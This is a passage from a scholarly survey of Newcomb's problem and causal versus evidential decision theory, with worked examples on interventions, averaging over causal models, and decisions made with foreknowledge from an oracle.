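That conclusion depends on which people we compare. Suppose the game takes place in many towns, with 80% one-boxers in half of them and 20% in the rest. Across all the towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers do better in every town. The kidney stone records show the same pattern, with stone size in place of the town. A one-boxer who doesn't know which kind of town they live in can still appeal to the overall averages, so the example weakens their argument without refuting it.

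The main argument is by cases. If participants knew exactly how their choice came to be correlated with the prediction, whether through their upbringing, their genes or the books in the local library, they would take both boxes. This is true for every possible explanation, so they should also take both when they don't know the explanation. Neal thinks people find this harder to see here than in the smoking lesion problem, where they only have to imagine having the lesion or not.

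Ahmed replies to a similar argument by John Pollock, in which the common cause is a gene and the player can take a test for it. The choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test. Ahmed argues that the player therefore faces a different problem before and after the test, so different acts may be rational, and that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. This seems right as a point of logic. Neal's cases show that the correlation can survive a good deal of self-knowledge without fantastic assumptions, but under EDT "both boxes whatever the explanation" does not imply "both boxes". Neal also limits the argument to predictors of this kind, and recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts.

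### Probabilities for one's own acts

All these calculations assume that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts while they deliberate. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that they should not. Spohn's 1977 argument starts from the common idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would bet on it. An agent who thinks taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both should pay $9,000 for a bet that returns $10,500 if they take one box, because the $1,500 gain exceeds the $1,000 loss. But they should refuse to pay $10 for a bet that returns $500 on the same condition. The second bet has much better odds, so no single probability of taking one box explains both decisions.

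Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers an agent who prefers one option and can bet on choosing it. Suppose a two-boxer can buy a bet that pays $100 if they take both boxes. At any price below $100, they profit by buying the bet and then taking both. If betting rates measure probabilities, the agent is certain that they will take both. But an agent who is certain that they won't take just one box no longer has one-boxing as an option, which leaves a theory of rational choice no options to rule out. Levi claims that such probabilities are useless for deliberation and that agents should not use them to calculate expected utilities, but he does not claim that assigning them is incoherent.

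This matters for EDT because P(s|a) is usually defined as P(s, a) divided by P(a), and that definition fails if P(a) does not exist. Levi applies this to Newcomb's problem, taking the predictor's reliability to mean that P(a|s) is high. To calculate P(s|a) from P(a|s), the agent also needs P(s), but P(a|s) and P(s) together determine P(a). In the standard example, P(A=1|S=1) is 0.86, P(A=1|S=2) is 0.14 and P(S=1) is 0.5, so P(A=1) has to be 0.5. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and does not set CDT against its rivals.

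Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that an agent can have a value for P(s|a) without having one for P(a), as long as some value for P(a) would be consistent with the agent's other probabilities. A record of how often one-boxers found the million could supply P(s|a) directly. Rabinowicz also warns that having both P(s|a) and P(a|s) for every act and state fixes P(a). P(s|a) and P(s) together usually fix P(a) too, and the formula for the gap between EDT and CDT requires both. However, agents don't need P(s) to see that EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, because CDT recommends both boxes whatever P(s) is.

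Rabinowicz also rejects the betting argument, arguing that an agent's probability for an act should depend on which bets they would accept in isolation, not on bets they would accept as part of a plan to perform the act. Levi answers that an agent who considers the bet in isolation is no longer deliberating about the act, so the dispute is partly about what deliberating means. The betting examples show that prices are a poor measure of probability when the bettor controls the outcome. The agent may still have a probability for the act, since people can be unsure what they will decide without wanting to bet on it.

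Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the Spohn–Levi view causes too many problems. Agents would have gaps in their probabilities whenever they deliberated, which would cause trouble for the standard accounts of conditional probability, independence and learning from evidence. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, agrees that some of the arguments for the view are bad but thinks Hájek overlooks its most plausible version.

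If Spohn and Levi are right that deliberating agents assign no probabilities to their own acts, the models of Skyrms and Huttegger can't be applied, because they track the agent's probability of taking both boxes. Neal's calculations for participants who know their category face the same problem, since they start from the participant's probability of choosing as others in the category do. CDT's formula doesn't need such a probability, because intervening removes the factor P(a|c).

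## Whether a choice counts as an intervention

CDT's formula omits the factor P(a|c), which is correct only if the agent's choice overrides the usual causes of the act. In their 1994 paper *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek argued that CDT and EDT disagree mainly about whether the choice overrides those causes. On their account, both can follow the same rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility conditional on that option, but EDT conditions on the act, while CDT conditions on an intervention to bring the act about.

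The intervention variable I_A makes this precise. If choosing means setting I_A, the expected utility of act a is

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s|I_A=a) × U(a, s)

I_A is independent of the prediction, so in the standard example P(S=1|I_A=1) is 0.5, although P(S=1|A=1) is 0.86. Players should therefore take both boxes if they think they are intervening and one box if they think they are not. Glymour and Meek do not say which of these beliefs players should hold. Pearl holds that agents should regard every genuine decision as an intervention.

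The proposal is attractive because it lets two-boxers keep the seemingly obvious principle that you should choose whatever you expect to leave you better off. Without the proposal, they have to give up that principle, because players of Newcomb's problem should expect to be better off if they take one box. Two-boxers usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, which Stern finds unsatisfying in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*. On Glymour and Meek's account, a player who intervenes to take both boxes should expect $1,000 more than one who intervenes to take one. The dispute then shifts from which of two norms is more intuitive to what choosing involves.

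Causal models also give a more direct reason for smoking in the lesion case than some older versions of CDT do. Ellery Eells complained that theories based on conditionals such as "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" give the right answer for the wrong reason. Stern (2016) agrees in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. People think the lesion is irrelevant to whether they should smoke because they cannot change it, and few have a theory about such conditionals.

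Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, also argues that we should understand CDT in terms of interventions. Part of the defence is that anyone who analyses a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit the causal structure they assume and the question they are asking. One-boxers could accept this method and use it to say exactly where they disagree, by insisting that the arrow from disposition to act stays in place when a player chooses. *Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* (2014) similarly argues that no decision theory can give a verdict without assumptions about the degrees of freedom in the situation, and that EDT and CDT make different ones.

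### Finding an intervention the agent can perform

If a choice is an intervention, some event in the world must serve as I_A. Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that there may be no suitable event.

A predictor can err because it has imperfect access to the disposition, or because the disposition does not fully determine the act. Suppose only the first is true. Each player's disposition fixes their act, and the predictor is 90% accurate because it reads dispositions from imperfect signs. An intervention would have to work through a cause of the act that is independent of the disposition, and here there is none. We can still delete the arrow from C to A on paper and calculate that P(S=1|do(A=1)) is 0.5. But under Glymour and Meek's rule, agents should condition on the event that an intervention occurs, which never happens in this system.

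Schwarz rejects the objection that these players have no real choice. He says they lack only a strong kind of free will, in which nothing beforehand determines what they choose, and he doesn't think this matters. Almost nobody thinks robots have that kind of freedom, but they still face decisions, and many people are interested in decision theory because they want to program robots.

Now suppose that the disposition does not fully determine the act, as in the standard example, where one player in ten acts out of character. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles cause this. To match the example, suppose the fluctuations move the hands of one player in five and produce either act with equal probability. They meet the technical definition of an intervention, because they set the act and are independent of the disposition. Players who take one box because of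 a fluctuation find the million half the time, as P(S=1|do(A=1)) implies, while those who take it because of their disposition find it 95% of the time. But players do not control the fluctuations, which do not even respond to their beliefs and desires. Conditioning on do(A=1) therefore gives the chance of finding the million when a twitch moves a player's hand, but players want to know the chance when they decide to take one box.

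Glymour and Meek therefore need an event that is both independent of the disposition and under the agent's control. Both conditions are hard to meet together, because what an agent controls by deliberating usually reflects the character and beliefs that the predictor studied. But a player who thinks of a new argument after the predictor has filled the boxes may act on something the predictor could not have foreseen. Whether this has happened depends on the particular player and predictor, and we cannot infer it from the mere fact that someone is choosing.

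Schwarz adds that even a real intervention can provide evidence when the agent is unsure of the objective chances. He concludes that CDT should be formulated without interventions, by averaging over causal hypotheses much as Lewis did.

### Whether rational norms cover only genuine choices

A defender of the proposal can accept that many acts are not interventions but deny that this matters. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a reply of this kind. On this view, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model, and norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. Players should therefore ignore the possibility that they are not intervening and take both boxes.

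In the standard example, the predictor correctly predicts 86% of one-boxers and 86% of two-boxers. A player who knows this and has no reason to expect to be an exception has good evidence of being predictable. According to the reply, this player should be confident that the choice is not genuine. Yet the player still has to leave with one box or two and does not know which it will be. The reply's advice is for a situation the player is probably not in. A one-boxer can accept the definition of "genuine" and ask what the player should do if the choice probably isn't genuine.

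The philosopher Michael Dummett made a similar point in 1986. J. L. Mackie had argued that if character determines a player's strategy, it is idle to ask which strategy is reasonable. Dummett replied that a player wavering between the options may despair at the thought that a psychologist already knows the outcome, but this thought does not help them decide or excuse them from deciding. The question would be idle only if the player expected to end up with the same number of boxes whatever they decided. Stern adopts this answer and adds that someone can deliberate about an act even if it is already true or false that they will do it in five minutes.

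Dummett's answer shows that predictable players have a decision to make, but not that they should make it by conditioning on the act. The dominance argument applies to them too, since the contents of the boxes are fixed whether or not the choice has causes. But two-boxers who rely on that argument are again defending a norm that one-boxers reject, which is the kind of disagreement Glymour and Meek hoped to replace. Stern, who is sympathetic to CDT, concedes that people who find this conception of choice too demanding may have the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

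### Predictors that leave no room to intervene

Stern argues that players should sometimes be certain that they are not intervening, as when the predictor is right in every possible case and not only in every recorded one. If the player could influence the act independently of the disposition, the act and the prediction would differ in some possible cases. They never do, so the player has no way to intervene. The player could have become someone who takes one box before the prediction was made, but it is now too late. Stern thinks the right comparison is between the values obtained by conditioning on the act, which are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

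Intervention can be just as impossible with an imperfect predictor as with a perfect one. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and nothing explains its errors. Each act then has an irreducible 95% chance of matching the prediction, much as some interpretations of quantum mechanics treat certain events as irreducibly random. If a player could intervene, that player's act would no longer have a 95% chance of matching.

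Stern also describes a predictor that is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. This time the air pressure explains the errors, but players cannot control it any more than they can control random twitches, so they should still be certain that they are not intervening. With either 95% accurate predictor, the expected value conditional on the choice is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both.

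At other times an agent should be certain that she is intervening. Stern's example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more often tired. But Moriah's plan to dye her skin does not depend on her iron level, so the correlation gives her no reason to hesitate. A defender of EDT can agree, because Moriah knows the colour will come from the dye.

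### Being unsure whether one is intervening

Many agents will fall between these extremes. Stern imagines 100 players, ten of whom have temporarily received the strong kind of free will without knowing it. The predictor is right 95% of the time, and all its errors are about those ten. Each player should then be 10% confident that they are intervening.

The natural way to extend Glymour and Meek's proposal is to average the two calculations. If L is the agent's confidence that they are intervening, the average is

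value(a) = L × EU(do(a)) + (1 − L) × EU(a)

where EU(a) is the expected utility conditional on the act. We can apply this to the standard example by supposing that its figures describe players who do not intervene. The probability of the million is then 0.5L + 0.86(1 − L) for a player who takes one box and 0.5L + 0.14(1 − L) for a player who takes both. The difference is 0.72(1 − L). Taking one box has the higher value as long as this difference is greater than 0.001, which is the case unless L exceeds about 0.9986.

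| Confidence L of intervening | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $860,000 | $141,000 |
| 0.5 | $680,000 | $321,000 |
| 0.9 | $536,000 | $465,000 |
| 0.99 | $503,600 | $497,400 |
| 0.9986 | about $500,500 | about $500,500 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

For a predictor that is 95% accurate, Stern finds a threshold of 899/900, or about 0.9989. The thresholds are this high because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were ten times the small one, players in the standard example should take both boxes once L passed about 0.86. With the usual prizes, two-boxers who accept the average need to be almost certain that their choice is an intervention, and it is hard to see how arguments about the nature of choice could make them that confident.

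The average can also mislead agents who take EU(a) from the predictor's overall record. Among the 100 players, the predictor is right about all of the ordinary players and half of those with the strong kind of free will, so the 95% figure already accounts for the possibility that a player is intervening. Averaging it with the interventional figures would count that possibility twice.

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, rejects the average for another reason: it treats every way of failing to intervene alike. Suppose that some children have an obsession with Halloween that makes them more likely to have yellowish skin and to lose their friends at school. Moriah does not know whether she has this obsession. It may be influencing her plan to dye her skin, so she should not be certain that she is intervening. She is still sure that iron deficiency is not influencing the plan, but the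 average leaves this out. Suppose also that 20% of all children and 60% of those with yellowish skin suffer from fatigue. If L is 0.5, the average puts Moriah's risk of fatigue at 40% if she dyes her skin, although she knows that the dye would leave it at 20%.

Stern's generalised rule represents the agent's intention as a separate node in the graph. In one of Moriah's possible graphs, the intention has no causes, which makes it an intervention. In another, the Halloween obsession causes it. She gives no weight to a graph in which iron deficiency causes it. Moriah calculates the value of forming the intention under each causal hypothesis and averages the results, weighting each by her confidence in that hypothesis. The risk of losing friends then counts against the dye to the extent that she thinks the obsession causes her intention, and the risk of fatigue does not count.

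In the standard example, only the disposition could be influencing the intention, so the generalised rule gives the same values as the simple average. This assumes that the causal hypotheses leave the prediction uncertain. As Schwarz points out, if each hypothesis specified what was in the box, taking both boxes would be better under every hypothesis.

In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like all psychopaths dead, unless the agent is one, and believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most philosophers think the agent should not press it. An intervention would not change the agent's probability of being a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing the button if that probability is low enough. Stern's generalised rule gives the popular verdict, because it implies that agents who believe only psychopaths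 press the button should be certain that they are not intervening, and should refrain.

In the smoking lesion, however, the rule can contradict the usual verdict that agents should smoke. With Cavalcanti's figures, agents should quit unless they are more than about 94% sure that they are intervening. Stern suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening. Even someone who assumes this has to ask how likely they are to be a psychopath before pressing the button, which draws their attention to what pressing it would reveal. Smoking is better with or without the lesion, so nothing prompts a similar thought. This may explain why people judge the cases differently, but it does not show that they are wrong about smoking. Someone who trusts the usual verdict can count it as evidence against the rule.

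Whether an intention counts as an intervention depends, as exogeneity does, on which variables the model includes. Moriah's intention is an intervention in a model that contains only iron, skin colour and fatigue. It may not be one if the model adds the Halloween obsession, and it cannot be one in a complete model of a deterministic universe.

### Which intervention an action performs

Even an agent who is free to intervene has to match the available actions to the variables in the model. Johnston and colleagues discuss body mass index. Dieting, stomach surgery and amputating a limb would all lower it, but they have different effects on health. A model with a single variable for body mass index makes a single prediction for an intervention that sets it to 25, and that prediction cannot be right for all three. Even if we don't expect the model to cover amputation, dieting and surgery are both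 reasonable ways to lose weight, and the model does not specify which of them the intervention represents.

"Taking one box" is a variable of the same kind. In the version of the standard example with muscle fluctuations, either a twitch or a disposition can make A equal 1, but the probability of the million is 0.5 if the cause is a twitch and 0.95 if it is a disposition.

An action can also fail to set the variable as intended. Johnston and colleagues imagine an author whose data show that romance novels sell better than science fiction. In the data, a book counts as romance if the bookseller classifies it as one, and the author's decision to write a romance affects that classification only indirectly. An author who has only written science fiction may write a bad romance, or might even write science fiction that the bookseller's algorithm misclassifies as romance.

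Johnston and colleagues therefore ask when the probabilities in past records carry over to one's own actions. The simplest assumption, much like Dawid's, is that the outcome depends on the variable in the same way in the records as in one's own actions. But this implies that a large enough set of records is interchangeable with experimental data, which is usually unreasonable. One-boxers in effect make this assumption about the act and the prediction, because they expect P(s|a) to hold for their own act as it did for past players.

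A weaker assumption, which Johnston and colleagues call precedent, is that people have already done everything the decision-maker could do, in all the circumstances the decision-maker could be in. The records include the consequences, but the decision-maker does not know which consequences followed from which action. Precedent alone does not justify treating an action as an intervention, but Johnston and colleagues show that it can when the data also contain a suitable conditional independence and the causal mechanisms are, roughly, unrelated to one another.

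*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that carelessly matching actions to interventions can make a causal model untestable. In its opening dialogue, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, X and Y, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that X causes Y, so she predicts that setting Y to 5 will not change X. Omar does something that sets Y to 5 but also changes X, and Sofia objects that he intervened on X as well. He tries something else, X stays the same, and Sofia declares that she was right. But if only actions that leave X unchanged count as interventions on Y, her prediction would have come true even if Y caused X.

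The problem is general. Suppose that an action counts as a particular intervention exactly when it produces the probabilities that the model predicts for that intervention. Every model that fits the observational data then passes every experimental test. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four plausible requirements together lead to this circular interpretation, at least for actions that change the probabilities at all:

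- If an action produces the probabilities that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted probabilities.
- Whether an action counts as one intervention does not depend on which others the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

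To make models testable, we have to give up at least one of these. For example, we can drop the first and count an action as an intervention only if it makes the variables it sets completely independent of their causes. If an action's results fit no intervention of this kind, we can reject the model. Jørgensen and colleagues think successful science often relies on such restrictions without stating them, for instance through experimental protocols and background knowledge.

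The reply about genuine choices risks the same circularity. If a choice is genuine only when it is independent of the prediction, no experiment could reveal a correlation between genuine choices and predictions. For the same reason, players cannot use the claim that genuine choices are interventions to work out whether their own choice is one. To make the claim testable, a two-boxer would have to say in advance which choices are interventions, such as those made after an hour of careful thought. If the predictor still correctly predicted 86% of the one-boxers and 86% of the two-boxers among players who had thought for an hour, careful thought would not be enough to make a choice an intervention.

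## When an intervention still carries evidence

Suppose a player passed such a test and could be certain that their choice was an intervention. Under Glymour and Meek's proposal, the player should then take both boxes, because an intervention on the act is independent of the prediction. But that independence holds only within a single causal model, and only for an agent who has observed none of the act's effects. Agents who are unsure which model is right, or who already know how one of the act's effects will turn out, can rationally treat their own intervention as evidence about something it does not cause.

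### Uncertainty about the model

Stern illustrates the first possibility with two meteorologists. Someone in New Orleans is certain that rain there and bad air in Shanghai on 31 July have no causal connection of any kind. A pessimistic meteorologist gives each event a probability of 0.8, and an optimistic one gives each 0.4. Both treat the events as independent. The person in New Orleans thinks the meteorologists are equally likely to be right, so they give bad air in Shanghai a probability of 0.6.

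Then it rains in New Orleans. Rain was twice as probable on the pessimist's forecast, so the probability that the pessimist is right rises from a half to two thirds. The probability of bad air rises with it:

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.667

The rain did not affect the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which forecaster to trust. On Stern's view, this does not violate the causal Markov condition, because the condition applies to the objective probabilities in each model that the agent takes seriously, not to the agent's own degrees of belief, which average over those models. Someone might still suspect that the rain and the air have a hidden common cause, but Stern replies that the reasoning works equally well if we replace the air in Shanghai with a European team's chances of winning the next World Cup.

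Schwarz makes the same point with the agent's own intervention in place of the rain. Let I_A be a free choice whether to smoke, and let O be an outcome that smoking does not affect. The agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses about the chances. On the first, an intervention to smoke and the outcome O each have probability 0.9. On the second, each has probability 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on both hypotheses, and before choosing, the agent gives O a probability of 0.5. An intervention to smoke makes the first hypothesis 90% likely, so

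P(O|I_A = smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By the same reasoning, an intervention not to smoke lowers the probability of O to 0.18. If O is desirable enough, Glymour and Meek's rule recommends smoking to bring it about, even though the agent is certain that smoking has no influence on it.

A short formula shows when this happens. Suppose the agent gives two models the weights w and 1 − w, and that an intervention i and a state s are independent in each. In the agent's own probabilities,

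P(i, s) − P(i) × P(s) = w(1 − w) × [P₁(i) − P₂(i)] × [P₁(s) − P₂(s)]

The left side is zero when i and s are independent. If the agent gives both models nonzero credence, independence requires one of the brackets to be zero, which means that the models agree about either the intervention or the state. In Schwarz's example the right side is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, and for the meteorologists it is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04.

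The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if there are two casinos and the player does not know which one they are in. In the first, 90% of the opaque boxes contain the million and 90% of players who intervene take one box. In the second, both figures are 10%. Within each casino, interventions are independent of predictions. The player's expected payoff, conditional on the intervention, is then $820,000 for taking one box and $181,000 for taking both. Neal's impersonal version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with populations in place of casinos.

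### Averaging over causal models

Stern's 2016 dissertation had already proposed a repair, which is to calculate expected utility separately within each causal model and then take an average:

EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_s P_K(s|do(a)) × U(a, s)

Each K is a causal model, consisting of a graph and probabilities that fit it. P_K stands for those probabilities, and Cr(K) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in K before acting. The rule uses Cr(K) for every act, so the result doesn't depend on anything an intervention might reveal about which model is right. In the first casino, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. In the second, taking one is worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. The averages are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so the rule recommends taking both.

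The calculation has the form of a back-door adjustment. The unknown model behaves like a common cause of the intervention and the state, since both are evidence about it. We remove the correlation between them as we would with a lesion, by holding each possible model fixed in turn and weighting the results by the models' prior probabilities.

The rule also gives a recommendation in a case that the records alone could not settle. In the earlier example, the agent could not tell whether smoking caused cancer or a lesion caused both. Quitting was better by 70 units of utility in the first model, and smoking was better by 10 in the second. Stern's rule therefore recommends quitting if the agent has a credence above one eighth in the first model.

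Lewis had averaged over dependency hypotheses in much the same way, but the philosopher James Joyce objected that such hypotheses are too detailed for anyone to hold beliefs about. Stern's causal models can be much smaller because they may leave out any variable that does not matter to the decision, as long as they include the common causes of the variables they contain.

Stern argues that the rule improves on Pearl's formula for expected utility because P(s|do(a)) may vary with the act for an agent who is unsure of the model, even if the act has no influence on s. This objection is correct if do(a) is an event on which the agent conditions. But we can instead define P(s|do(a)) for an uncertain agent as the average of P_K(s|do(a)), weighted by Cr(K). Pearl's formula and Stern's then give the same expected utilities, and the exogeneity axiom still holds when the agent is unsure of the model.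 If s is not an effect of the act in any model, intervening on the act leaves the probability of s unchanged in each one, so the average is unchanged too.

Schwarz argues that an agent who averages in this way no longer needs do(a). The contents of the box are settled by the time the player chooses, so the player can use two models with the same graph, one in which the million is certainly in the box and one in which it certainly is not. Within either model, the choice gives no further evidence about the box, so conditioning on the act gives the same result as conditioning on an intervention. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each model.

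This works if the models are specific enough. A smoker may have only one model, from a medical journal, in which half the population has the lesion. If she conditions on smoking within that model, she gets EDT's answer. To avoid that answer without using do(a), she has to split the model into one for people with the lesion and one for people without it, and weight them by how common the lesion is. She also has to know to split it by the lesion and not by the tar in her lungs, which smoking affects. So Schwarz's version doesn't use the operator, but it requires the same causal knowledge.

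### Refusing to average, or restricting the chances

Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019), in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, avoid the problem by representing an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of averaging the models into one. In the casino example the set would have two members, one for each casino. Interventions are independent of predictions in both members, and taking two boxes is the better choice under each. The set must not contain averages of its members, because independence fails in those. But some philosophers, including Levi, think that such sets must contain all the averages.

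It is also unclear what agents should do if they have a view about how probable each member of the set is. Zhang and colleagues call this an important question and leave it open, though they consider it "obviously unreasonable" to ignore such views. Stern thinks the agent should average. Someone evenly divided between thinking a coin is fair and thinking it has two heads should surely give heads a probability of 0.75, and according to Stern nearly all defenders of imprecise probabilities agree. *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* raises a further difficulty, arguing that "independence" can mean several things once probabilities are imprecise, and that none of these meanings gives a compelling basis for reading the graph causally. When the members of the set favour different acts, as the two cancer models do, the agent needs a further rule for choosing between them.

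In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern keeps the averages and instead restricts what counts as a genuine choice. One proposal, Chance Indifference, is that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance. A weaker one, Chance Transparency, is that agents must be certain what the chances of their options are, whatever those chances may be. Either way, an agent who believes that the condition holds will take seriously only models that agree about the probability of each intervention. Call this probability c. In the agent's own probabilities,

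P(i|s) = [Σ_K Cr(K) × P_K(i) × P_K(s)] / [Σ_K Cr(K) × P_K(s)] = c

The first step uses the independence of i and s within each model. The second takes P_K(i) outside the sum, since it is always c. Because P(i) is also c, learning s does not change the probability of i, so the two are independent. Intuitively, if an intervention has the same probability under every model, performing it cannot be evidence for one model over another.

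Glymour and Meek's original account treats the intervention variable as actually "off" and its other values as hypothetical. This gives every intervention a probability of zero in every model, which might seem to satisfy the condition. But Stern points out that we then cannot condition on an intervention in the ordinary way, because the definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. The agent would no longer be asking what is likely given an actual choice, and the rule would no longer be a form of EDT.

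Chance Indifference is demanding because it implies that people whose upbringing makes them much more likely to take one box are not making a genuine choice. Chance Transparency allows such influences, but requires people to know exactly how strong they are. Stern's earlier rule gives CDT's recommendations without any claim about the chances of choices. But it gives up the principle that agents should maximise expected utility conditional on their choice, which was much of the appeal of Glymour and Meek's proposal. The restriction on chances is therefore worth accepting only to someone who wants both that principle and CDT's recommendations.

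### Foreknowledge of an effect

An agent who is certain of the causal model can still lose the independence by learning about the future. Philosophers' usual example is an oracle or a crystal ball whose reports are caused by the later events they describe. Perhaps nobody will ever have such a source, but as Rabinowicz has pointed out, people who trust psychics believe they have one, and they make decisions with that belief.

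CDT can handle some knowledge of the future. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle has told the agent that the coin will land tails. A version of CDT that used only the objective chance of heads would value the bet at $25 and wrongly recommend it. Gallow instead holds fixed whatever the choice does not affect, including how the coin lands. The agent then expects to lose $50 by betting and declines.

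More generally, learning about one non-effect of an act can correlate the act with other non-effects, but it does not make an intervention on the act evidence about them. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives the example of Muggsy, whose planet has two genetic conditions that make people short. One also inclines them to smoke, and the other causes lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short. If he smokes, he probably has the first condition, which would explain his height, so he is less likely to have the second. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, even though he dislikes it. He has no such reason if his smoking is an intervention, because an intervention removes the arrow from the first condition to smoking.

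The difficulty arises when the evidence concerns an effect of the act. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked have a lower death rate than those whose mothers did not. Low weight has several causes, and most of the others are more dangerous than smoking, so learning that the mother smoked makes those causes less likely, even though smoking does not protect the baby. Stern turns this into a decision problem in which a woman early in pregnancy learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight and must decide whether to take up smoking, which she would find slightly unpleasant.

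To put numbers on the problem, let G be a serious genetic condition with a probability of 0.1 that always causes low weight. Without it, the probability of low weight is 0.2 if the woman smokes and 0.02 if she does not. Let B be low birth weight. The total probability of low weight is then

P(B|do(smoke)) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

P(B|do(not smoke)) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

All babies with the condition are underweight, so to find its probability given low weight we divide 0.1 by each of these figures:

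P(G|do(smoke), B) = 0.1/0.28 ≈ 0.357

P(G|do(not smoke), B) = 0.1/0.118 ≈ 0.847

Suppose the condition reduces utility by 100 and smoking reduces it by 5, ignoring smoking's other harms. With the oracle's report, the expected utility conditional on an intervention is about −41 for smoking and −85 for not smoking. The woman would therefore take up smoking to make it more likely that her baby is free of a condition she cannot influence. Without the report, the expected utilities would be −15 for smoking and −10 for not smoking.

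In the graph A → B ← G, smoking (A) and the condition (G) both cause low weight (B). Low weight is therefore a collider, and observing it opens the path between smoking and the condition. The exogeneity axiom does not apply, because its derivation from Rule 3 assumed that we had observed nothing. Once we observe B, we keep any arrows into A under the rule's proviso, since A is an ancestor of B. Cutting them would not block the open path anyway, because that path starts with an arrow out of A.

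Rule 2 still applies, because smoking and the condition have no common cause in this model. Given low weight, P(G|do(a), B) therefore equals P(G|a, B), and the woman's expected utilities are the same whether or not she regards her choice as an intervention. Someone who follows Glymour and Meek will smoke, as EDT recommends, and someone who thinks that only effects matter will not. Gallow concludes from a similar case that Glymour and Meek misdiagnosed the dispute. EDT and CDT disagree about how to choose, and would still disagree if everyone accepted that choices are interventions.

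### Updating before or after the intervention

The figures 0.357 and 0.847 come from intervening first and then taking account of the low weight. Hitchcock recommends this order for decisions with foreknowledge. Gallow recommends the opposite order, in which the agent first updates on all the evidence and then considers what each act would change.

In Hitchcock's order, we first set whether the women smoke and then look only at the underweight babies. If we make all the women in 1,000 pregnancies smoke, 280 babies are underweight, and 100 of those have the condition. If we make all the women abstain instead, 118 babies are underweight, including the same 100 with the condition. The condition is rarer among the underweight babies when the women smoke, but only because smoking adds 162 underweight babies who do not have it.

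In Gallow's order, we start with what the women would do anyway. Suppose that half of them would smoke. Then 199 babies are underweight, 140 with mothers who smoke and 59 with mothers who do not. Of the 199, 100 have the condition, so its probability is about 0.503. If we now change what any of these women do, no baby gains or loses the condition, so the probability is the same whether the woman smokes or abstains, and she has no reason to smoke.

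However, changing what the women do can make the oracle wrong. Of the 140 underweight babies whose mothers smoke, 90 do not have the condition. If their mothers had abstained, about 88 would have had a normal weight. In Hitchcock's order, what the agent foreknows remains true under every act, while in Gallow's it is true of what the agent will actually do but may be false of the alternative.

Gallow's order also requires the woman to have a probability for smoking, because she updates on low weight before the intervention. CDT's formula did not previously need this probability. If she was certain that she would smoke, the probability of the condition is 0.357 for both acts, and if she was certain that she would abstain, it is 0.847 for both. Since the two acts always share the same figure, her preference does not change in this example. But if Levi is right that deliberating agents have no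 probabilities for their own acts, she cannot do the calculation.

Sometimes the agent's probability for the act does affect the recommendation. In the pauper's problem, which Lewis also discussed, a pauper will go into battle tomorrow. The chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without, but armour costs the pauper's life savings. An oracle announces that the pauper will survive. In Hitchcock's order, survival is certain either way, so buying armour is a waste. In Gallow's, if x is the pauper's probability of buying the armour, and survival is worth ten times as much as the savings, the expected utilities are

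buying: 9 + x

not buying: 11 − 9x

Buying is better if x is above one fifth. Someone who expects to buy armour should think that the armour is probably what will save them, and someone who expects not to buy it should think that they will be lucky. Gallow agrees that advice should not depend on what agents expect to do, but points out that CDT already has this problem without foreknowledge, such as when Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will visit and is waiting there. The more confident the traveller is of going to one city, the better the other looks.

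Gallow's main case for updating first is an example with two Christmas presents. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You know which present is yours, but not what is in it. You have to put a sticker on one of them, and an oracle says the one you choose will contain the toy. Suppose all four combinations of contents and sticker were equally likely before the oracle spoke. In Hitchcock's order, you are certain to get the toy if you put the sticker on your own present, and certain to get the coal if you put it on the other. In Gallow's order, your chance of getting the toy is 50% either way.

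Gallow imagines a friend who can see inside the presents. If you were willing to pay $90 to put the sticker on your own present, the friend would think you were wasting the money, whatever was inside. This argument should persuade anyone who already accepts CDT. A one-boxer will reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that you can't see what the friend sees and have to act on your own evidence.

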